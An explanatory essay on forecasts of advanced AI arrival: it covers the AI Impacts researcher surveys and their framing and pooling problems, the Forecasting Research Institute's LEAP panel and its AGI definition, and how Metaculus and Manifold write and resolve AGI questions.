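The fourth wave went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. The 2024 figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian financial news site. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. After removing people invited by mistake, they analysed the remaining 1,580.

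| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | about 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% year for HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% year for FAOL | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two surveys. Some of the 13-year change could have come from inviting people at four more venues, but where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two venues had very similar opinions to the others. The question wording also hardly changed, so the direction of the trend is easier to trust than any of the dates.

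The respondents expected AI to be able to do most of the 39 tasks much sooner. They gave at least a 50% chance that an AI system could build a payment processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same for writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's. They expected a longer wait before AI could install the wiring in a new home (17 years), research and write a high-quality machine learning paper (19 years) or solve long-standing problems in mathematics (27 years).

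### A year or a probability

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing). A respondent with a settled opinion would describe the same probability curve under either framing.

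*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the medians and percentiles for each version, calculated from the raw answers.

| Question about HLMI, 2023 | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

The median researcher gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years when asked for a year, but a 30% chance when asked for a probability. With the second wording, the chance did not reach 50% until 40 years out. Either 20-year figure could be accurately quoted as what AI researchers believe.

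The effect also appears with nearer, more ordinary milestones. When respondents were asked for the chance that machines could fully take over the job of a retail salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When respondents were asked for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, only about 15% gave a date later than 2043.

After curve fitting and pooling, the 50% point for HLMI is 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities answers and 34 years away in the fixed-years answers. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and their published date of 2047, 24 years away, falls between them. Anchoring may explain part of the gap, since people who see 10, 20 and 40 years listed on a form could assume those are the sensible years to spread their probability over.

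### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. The 2023 answers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and Portfolio reports a gap of 56 years in the 2024 wave. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The gap is surprising because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job.

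Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason but list several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. A rough calculation from Adamczewski's figures suggests that this can't be the main cause. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance. If achieving HLMI also means achieving FAOL, the second figure should be at least the first multiplied by the chance of no disruption, so that chance could be no higher than 12.3 / 34.7, or about 35%. Respondents would then have to put the chance of a serious disruption to science within 20 years at about 65% or more, which is hard to believe of people who were also predicting rapid progress.

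The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, so many respondents may have been thinking of jobs like their own. Somebody who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date than somebody who has only read the words "every task". A future survey could test this by putting the same list of occupations before the HLMI question for a random half of the sample. If that half gave HLMI dates several decades later than the other half, the list would be the cause.

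Two other explanations are about how respondents read the question. They may associate physical work more with occupations than with tasks, or they may have estimated when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction.

Readers mostly hear about the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and not the one for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

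### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplied three points, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. (These are the median answers for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities version.) To combine the two framings, or to compare surveys from different years, the analyst needs a probability for every year and not only these three. The team therefore fitted a curve to each person's points, using the gamma distribution. Under this distribution, the chance that the milestone arrives around year t is proportional to:

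t^(k − 1) × e^(−t / θ)

The shape k controls how the curve bends, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. A computer looks for the values that make this error as small as possible:

Error = Σ (stated probability − probability on the curve)², summed over the three points

A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fit the answers above well, giving calculated probabilities of 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years.

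A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's points exactly, and some of the fits were poor. One person gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The fitting formula treats this as a small error because the difference is only ten percentage points, but the fitted odds are hundreds of times higher than the respondent's. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. When he replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed, possibly because most of the original fits were acceptable.

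### Pooling the curves

The next step is to combine hundreds of curves into one, and the choice of method matters a good deal. For each year, Grace's team averages the probabilities that all respondents gave for the milestone having arrived by then.

A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a 10% chance is odds of 1/9. To pool two forecasts, the analyst multiplies their odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. Adamczewski's example starts with forecasts of 1% and 10%:

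√(1/99 × 1/9) = 0.0335, and 0.0335 / 1.0335 = 3.2%

| Forecasts | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The lower forecast in the second row is a tenth of the lower forecast in the first. This barely changes the ordinary average but reduces the geometric mean of odds by more than two thirds. The geometric mean is better if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure, because the ordinary average loses most of the information in her forecast. But experts are often overconfident, and if she was, the ordinary average is better because her error would dominate the geometric mean.

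The geometric mean of odds can't be used directly on this survey, because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% in any given year that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. A single forecast of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other forecasts are. An analyst can avoid this by setting a minimum and maximum for the forecasts, but the result then depends heavily on those limits. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average behaves roughly like a geometric mean with limits of 10% and 90%. He thinks these limits are too severe, since half of the respondents were explicitly asked for the years by which the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

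Averaging the years works even less well than averaging the probabilities. Some people wrote that a milestone would never happen, and the team recorded this as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is therefore about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Three answers of "never" among fewer than 400 people would be enough to produce that mean.

Adamczewski chose the median, the value with half of the respondents above it and half below. The median differs from the average when answers are skewed. The average chance of FAOL within 50 years was 25%, but the median was 10%, because a minority gave high probabilities. He also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because he considered them two wordings of one question.

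| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The first two rows are his own rerun of the original method, which gives 2110 for FAOL where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The date of 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers, and a different weighting would change it. Merging them at least makes it harder to quote 2047 and leave out the other date. Using the median is harder to defend as an improvement, and Adamczewski rates his confidence in it as "very low". It has a large effect on the later dates, making his 80% year earlier than the 80% year for either question under the old method. That method averages the responses, so people who put full automation of labour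 centuries away, or ruled it out, hold the average probability down for centuries. The median doesn't depend on how low the most sceptical respondents' probabilities are. Adamczewski advises against quoting any single 50% year, and suggests saying that researchers think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

The table also helps explain why some of the published dates change so much between surveys. The average curve for FAOL takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, and another 733 years to reach 80%. On a slope that flat, a fairly small change in people's probabilities can move the 50% year by decades. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but this doesn't necessarily mean that expert opinion changed greatly. Over the same period, the dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later.

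### The people who did not answer

Critics of the survey have mostly worried that researchers who fear AI were more likely to take part. The concern is reasonable, given the 15% response rate. Grace's first reply, in the AI Impacts FAQ, is that this rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

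This is a fair defence of the team's effort, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased result. The standard formula for the error in an average is:

Bias = (share who did not answer) × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

Suppose the people who didn't reply would have put the chance of HLMI within 20 years ten percentage points lower than those who did. At the earlier wave's response rate of 15%, the published average would then be 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points too high. At the 2024 rate of 10%, it would be 9 points too high. The fall in the response rate by itself therefore adds only half a point to the error. The error depends much more on how the two groups differ, and the team has no answers from the people who didn't reply.

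Grace has several kinds of indirect evidence that the difference is small. The invitation did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the last page, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm. Their median probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

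That result makes it hard to attribute the 5% to worried researchers being more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence about the dates, because researchers who are excited by fast progress might also be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it. To check the dates, the team can only compare groups whose backgrounds it was able to look up. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. A fully representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only around a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have changed the results much.

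Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and that her team could do more to measure it. She suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 to respond. If those who responded only for the larger sum gave the same answers as everyone else, there would be less reason to worry about those who never responded.

Paying respondents would not bring in researchers who weren't on the list. According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. The missing researchers may well hold different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at the companies. Sacher,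 Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed staff at Anthropic, one of these companies, and found that 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. They did not compare Anthropic's staff with other AI researchers, so how much those two groups differ remains unknown.

Including more company staff would therefore probably make the predicted dates earlier, but it is less clear that it would make them more accurate. These staff see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also chose to work at companies betting on fast progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a milder form of the same problem affects the whole survey, because people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to enter it.

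### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

A second group of objections concerns the people who did answer. In 2023, 196 respondents, or about 7%, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell for later deadlines. Such answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Grace and colleagues removed these answers but could not remove the framing effects, so they conclude that even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

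The team offers a partial defence: the average of many inaccurate guesses can be quite accurate. This works when people err in different directions, so that their mistakes cancel out, but a framing effect is a mistake everybody shares. If the fixed-years version makes people give later dates, even a million respondents would give a very precise average that is still too late. Asking the question in two ways and reporting both, as the team does, shows roughly how large such errors are, but not which version is closer to the truth.

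Expertise in AI research is different from skill at forecasting. Most respondents have no track record of forecasts about AI, and the pooled curve weights them all equally, however carefully they answered. Cooke's panels give reason to take this concern seriously, since most experts in them failed a calibration test on questions from their own fields. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that they are better used to prompt more careful analysis than as exact numbers to act on.

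She argues that the survey is still worth running because guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology or speed it up already relies on some view of the future, and she would rather have the stated guesses of thousands of informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials. She also points out that people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it. A survey can refute that claim even if all its forecasts are wrong, because the claim is about what researchers think.

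### How far apart the answers are

For the same reason, the survey is most informative about disagreement. In Adamczewski's analysis of the merged answers, a quarter of researchers in 2023 put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Many respondents seem unaware of how much they disagree. When the team asked how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

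The spread is also easy to miss because the graphs in the original papers show a narrow band around the average curve. Adamczewski warns that some readers may mistake this band for the range of expert opinion. It is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it is narrow because so many people took part. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph. He adds that some of this spread comes from the framing effects, so it may be more accurate to call expert opinion unstable than divided.

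Agreement among the researchers would not have shown that they were right either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the survey's question about human extinction or permanent loss of power. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers' answers in 2023. The models probably agreed more closely mainly because they learned from overlapping text, rather than because they knew more about the future. That text may have included the survey's own results, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

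Opinions may also have changed since the last wave went out in December 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 researchers that Cybernews, a technology news site, ran in October 2026. Cybernews defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 44% of respondents expected AGI within five years and a further 22% said it already exists, so they disagreed even about whether the milestone has been reached. This result can't be compared with the 2042 forecast to find a trend, because Cybernews asked respondents to choose a period rather than give probabilities, and its definition of AGI is much less demanding than HLMI.

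## Expert panels and forecasting platforms: how a question is made resolvable

The AI Impacts surveys define their milestones but have no judge, so it is unclear who would decide in 2047 whether machines can do every task. Expert panels put new questions to the same people over time, and forecasting platforms let anyone make a forecast and revise it at any time. The organisers of both want to score the answers, so they have to write resolution criteria first. This is difficult for AGI, which has no agreed definition.

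### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes monthly surveys of what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Only 20 of them worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP, like the AI Impacts survey, may have too few people from the leading companies.

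For comparison, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions as the experts. The superforecasters were selected for accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually about geopolitics, and the public sample is weighted to match the population of the United States. If the experts eventually score better than the superforecasters, that will be evidence that knowing about AI helps in forecasting it. So far the groups' forecasts are fairly similar. Profession also explains little of the disagreement among the experts. The institute compared the four kinds of expert two at a time and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

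Each wave of questions has its own themes. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, which was about AI's effect on AI research and on the companies that do it. Panellists give reasons for their numbers, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The organisers use some of this writing to create new questions. They once asked panellists to list the cognitive limitations of current AI, then asked in a later wave what share of the experts would still consider each of the most common answers a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

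A panel's main advantage is that its organisers can ask the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from the eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026). Both times, panellists estimated AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New respondents can't have caused this rise, whereas the AI Impacts team had to check for that when it added four venues. Although the averages changed little, 15% of participants raised their estimate, and 11% lowered it, by more than a full level.

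LEAP's organisers want to reward accuracy. Many of their questions are easy to settle because they are about published figures, such as electricity use, benchmark scores or the length of tasks AI can complete, but whether AGI exists is much harder to settle.

### LEAP's definition of AGI, clause by clause

In the eighth wave, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI in detail, and each clause of the definition affects what would count as AGI.

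| Clause | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system is commercially available | A system that its developer keeps for internal use doesn't count | Whether sale to a few approved customers is enough |
| It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional | Matching an average worker isn't enough | How to rank people in jobs with no common measure, such as management |
| In every primarily non-physical occupation | One exception is enough to prevent a "yes" | Which side of the line nurses and teachers are on |
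| Based on 2025 performance | Workers can't raise the bar later by using better tools | How anyone will reconstruct the 2025 standard decades later |
| On at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job | People may still be needed for the rest | How finely to divide a job into tasks |
| Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour | Systems that are far too expensive to use don't count | Whose wages to use, since pay for the same work varies between countries |

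The word "every" makes this definition of AGI strict, because a system that beat the best lawyers, accountants and translators at everything would still fail if it were mediocre at one small office occupation. The "90%" threshold makes it more lenient, because a system could qualify without ever learning the last tenth of the tasks in each office job, even if every office still needed people.

LEAP's definition is looser than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person, up to £200 an hour where a person costs £40. It is stricter because it requires the machine to perform at the level of the best tenth of professionals. LEAP's dates and the AI Impacts dates are therefore forecasts of different events, and the difference between them doesn't show which group is more optimistic.

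Even the institute's own summary of the results defines the milestone inconsistently. A footnote describes it as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. "Top human performance" is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, "vast majority" is vaguer than 90%, and the footnote omits the cost limit.

### Turning a conditional forecast into an ordinary one

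The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute also asked when they would agree, assuming they do so before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these probabilities are conditional, they have to be multiplied by 80% to get unconditional ones.

| By | Chance if the panel ever agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
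|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between those years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The institute's heading for these results omits the condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which many readers will take to mean a 50% chance by 2050.

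The superforecasters gave similar answers, with a probability of 80% and a conditional median of 2047, which gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2047.

This multiplication is exact for one person's answers but only approximate for a group's median answers, because the median expert on the first question may not be the median expert on the second.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
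|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 15% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' overall probabilities is 15%. With different answers, multiplying the medians could instead give a figure that is too low. The institute could avoid this error by multiplying each panellist's answers first and then taking the median. Until it publishes that figure, 40% by 2050 is a reasonable reading of the results, but it may not match what the typical expert believes.

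The remaining 20% is the chance that most panellists will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists, not the chance that nobody will build it. An expert might expect capable systems but doubt that her colleagues will ever accept that they meet the definition.

### When a panel is the judge

Intersubjective resolution means settling a question by what a panel later says instead of by a measurement. It lets organisers score forecasts about things nobody can measure, such as whether AI progress has been fast. But forecasters are then predicting what the panel will say rather than the outcome itself, and in 2025 this difference led the institute to misreport one of its results.

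In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and write respectable short stories but not good novels. In the "rapid progress" scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute first published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

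The share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability that progress will be rapid, as two hypothetical panellists show. G is certain that progress will be moderate, but she expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. H thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so dramatic that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Averaged over these two possibilities, the share H expects is also 23%, although G puts the chance of rapid progress at zero and H puts it at 23%.

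More generally, let q be a panellist's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share that she expects to choose it anyway if progress is not. Then:

Expected share = qa + (1 − q)b

This formula can be used to find the probability that lies behind an answer of 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Share choosing it if not (b) | Implied chance of rapid progress (q) |
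|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

An answer of 23% can therefore mean almost anything from "practically impossible" to "more than one chance in four", depending on how the panellist expects her colleagues to vote, which the institute didn't ask.

Bouchard (2025) made this criticism in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and compared the error to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with the chance of winning. A candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning. In another of Bouchard's examples, an organiser asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% should apparently answer 100%, and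 someone who puts it at 49% should answer 0%.

The right answer to the volcano question depends on the scoring. Under squared error, which the institute uses, the best answer is the expected share, 51% or 49%. The answer would then give the forecaster's probability, because volcanologists won't disagree about whether a volcano has erupted. But respondents would have to know the scoring rule and work out its consequences, and experts are much more likely to disagree about whether progress was rapid. The LEAP question, with its scenarios, was more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it.

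One of the white paper's authors replied to Bouchard, in a personal capacity, that this kind of question lets the organisers reward accuracy. Nobody can score a panellist's private opinion of what counts as rapid. The author at first defended calling the results probabilities, as long as the paper made clear that they referred to which scenario would be the best match. Another forum user, titotal, then persuaded the institute that the wording was wrong. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed it, and the paper now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

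The correction was right, but it can't fix the data already collected, because nobody knows how many panellists answered the question as written and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress. The problem affects only one of the paper's 18 questions. Staff at the institute argued that the paper's main findings had other support, which seems fair, although this question came closer than most to measuring how fast panellists expect AI to advance overall.

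Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario describes very capable AI, so panellists could not choose stagnation and may have been anchored on fast progress. The author answered that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it. Neither reply settles whether the wording affected the answers. To test that, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a set of scenarios that starts with stagnation and compare the results. The exchange also shows that the panel's job in 2030 will be hard, because its members will have to agree on how far AI has come when they already disagree about what it can do today.

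The AGI question from 2026 avoids confusing shares with probabilities because panellists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, which either happens or doesn't. Their answers are still forecasts of opinion. If LEAP ends in 2028 as planned, somebody will have to assemble a new panel to settle the question in 2050, and its members may have different standards.

### Metaculus's lists of tests

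Metaculus resolves its questions on general AI with tests, whereas LEAP uses a vote. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an early version of what is now its "weakly general AI" question, required a single system to pass four tests that are easy for a typical college-educated person. A later, harder Metaculus question asks about the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* uses the same criteria for a prediction market.

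| Weakly general AI (early wording) | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which expert questioning favours the humans |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on average on a large set of exam questions from many fields, and at least 75% in each field |
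| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges converse with people and with a machine and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", where the reader needs common sense to know what "it" refers to.

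Both questions require the system to be "unified", so that a developer can't pass by bundling four separate programs. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. A public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers settles either question. In a dispute, the person who wrote the question and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

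In August 2025, the median date on Metaculus was April 2027 for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) and July 2032 for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Metaculus has more recent figures, from October 2026, based on about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

| | Median, August 2025 | Median, October 2026 | Quartiles, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
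| Weakly general AI | 19 April 2027 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 |
| First general AI system | July 2032 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 and October 2036 |

The date for general AI moved 20 months earlier while the date for weakly general AI moved more than four months later. The fourth test, the Atari game, may be part of the reason. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* relays a claim by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that language models have passed every other test. The claim needs checking, and the three passes it lists are by three different models, while the question requires one system to pass every test. But if it is roughly right, the date for weakly general AI now depends largely on when someone decides to have a leading model learn a 1984 video game, which has little to do with how general AI has become.

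The lower quartile for weakly general AI has already passed, which can be reasonable under the question's criteria. The official date is when the successful system was first publicly described, even if the judges accept it later, so a forecaster who thinks an existing system will eventually qualify should put some probability on past dates.

Metaculus's median for general AI is around 20 years earlier than LEAP's conditional median of 2050, partly because the definitions differ. Metaculus requires a robot but otherwise a fairly short list of tests, while LEAP requires superiority in every office occupation. The forecasters are also different people, so the whole gap can't be attributed to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly concludes that definitions account for some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people who use the same definition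 and have the same information still disagree a lot.

### How criteria fail

A question becomes harder to resolve when the test it relies on is discontinued. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* notes that one of the four tests in the question about weakly general AI depends on a prize that nobody awards any more. The organisers last held the contest in 2019, in a very different format, so forecasters now have to guess what a judge would consider equivalent. The post rates this the hardest of the four tests because the judges actively try to expose the machine. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended directly on the prize, and Metaculus eventually resolved it as "ambiguous".

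Two questions about an annual Winograd schema contest ended as ambiguous, so the forecasts will never count for or against the people who made them. In *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, by a user called Anthony, 72 people forecast whether there would be significant progress, with a median of 33%. In Anthony's *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (2018), 77 people forecast a winning score of about 89. Losing such questions can also distort the overall record. If questions become ambiguous mostly when researchers lose interest in an old test, perhaps because it has become too easy, the remaining questions are not a fair sample of AI progress.

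Organisers can also change the criteria while a question is open. The Manifold copy of the criteria for general AI requires at least 75% in every exam subject. The March 2026 version, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, drops that requirement and keeps only the 90% average. A system that averaged 95% but scored 74% in one subject would have failed under the first wording and passed under the second. The change may well be sensible, since a few faulty exam questions could block an excellent system. But anyone who forecast before the change and never updated is now on record as forecasting a slightly different event.

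Long-running questions are especially prone to these problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. In August 2025, both Metaculus questions had closing dates at the very end of the 22nd century.

A third kind of failure is when a system meets the criteria without having the intended ability. A robot trained only on model car kits might build the Ferrari but be unable to assemble flat-pack furniture. The criteria for general AI require a system that can "reliably" pass the Turing test but accept a single demonstration, so one lucky success could be enough. The developers' own statement could also be enough, although they have an interest in making it. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders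 put the chance that the successful system will fall short of real AGI at 76%. This figure is little more than an informal poll, because the market had seven traders and its creator will settle it by personal judgement.

Conversely, a language model could be intelligent enough to pass a Turing test but fail because it refuses an offensive request that a human contestant would have accepted, or because its developers trained it to admit that it is an AI.

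One way to avoid these problems is to ask about something simpler. Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025* needed no definition of AGI, because anyone could check whether a laboratory had made the claim, and Metaculus resolved it as "no". But the easiest questions to resolve are often the least informative about AI. This one was about what companies choose to announce, and a laboratory might build AGI without saying so or claim it too early.

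### What market prices add

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 30p for a contract that pays £1 implies a probability of roughly 30%, and traders who think this is too low push the price up by buying. Traders can react to news within minutes, and more confident traders can stake more, whereas the AI Impacts surveys give every respondent equal weight.

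Markets also reward people for reading the rules. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had 268 traders and stood at 29% in March 2025. One trader bet 500 mana (Manifold's play currency) on "no" because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to take part because the outcome depended on the agreement of "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased. A market price is therefore a forecast of how the question will resolve, and a trader who expects AI to progress quickly may still have good reason to bet on "no".

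When few people trade, one person's bet can set the price. The Manifold market that copies Metaculus's criteria for general AI had 23 traders and an expected year of 2036. Metaculus's median was earlier, November 2030, but the two figures may not conflict. Manifold gives an average, which is sensitive to very late dates, on a scale that runs to 2100. Metaculus's forecasters put a quarter of their probability after October 2036, which could easily bring the average of their own distribution to 2036 or later.

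A larger market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, has about 1,100 traders and is on when an AI system will be able to pass a demanding Turing test. Its expected year was 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 by May. News about AI is unlikely to explain an eight-year shift in two months. The scale also ends at 2050, so traders can't give a later date. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI in 2032 and a 50% chance of it some time after 2050. If the later half is counted as 2050, her average is 2041, even though she doesn't expect AGI to arrive that year.

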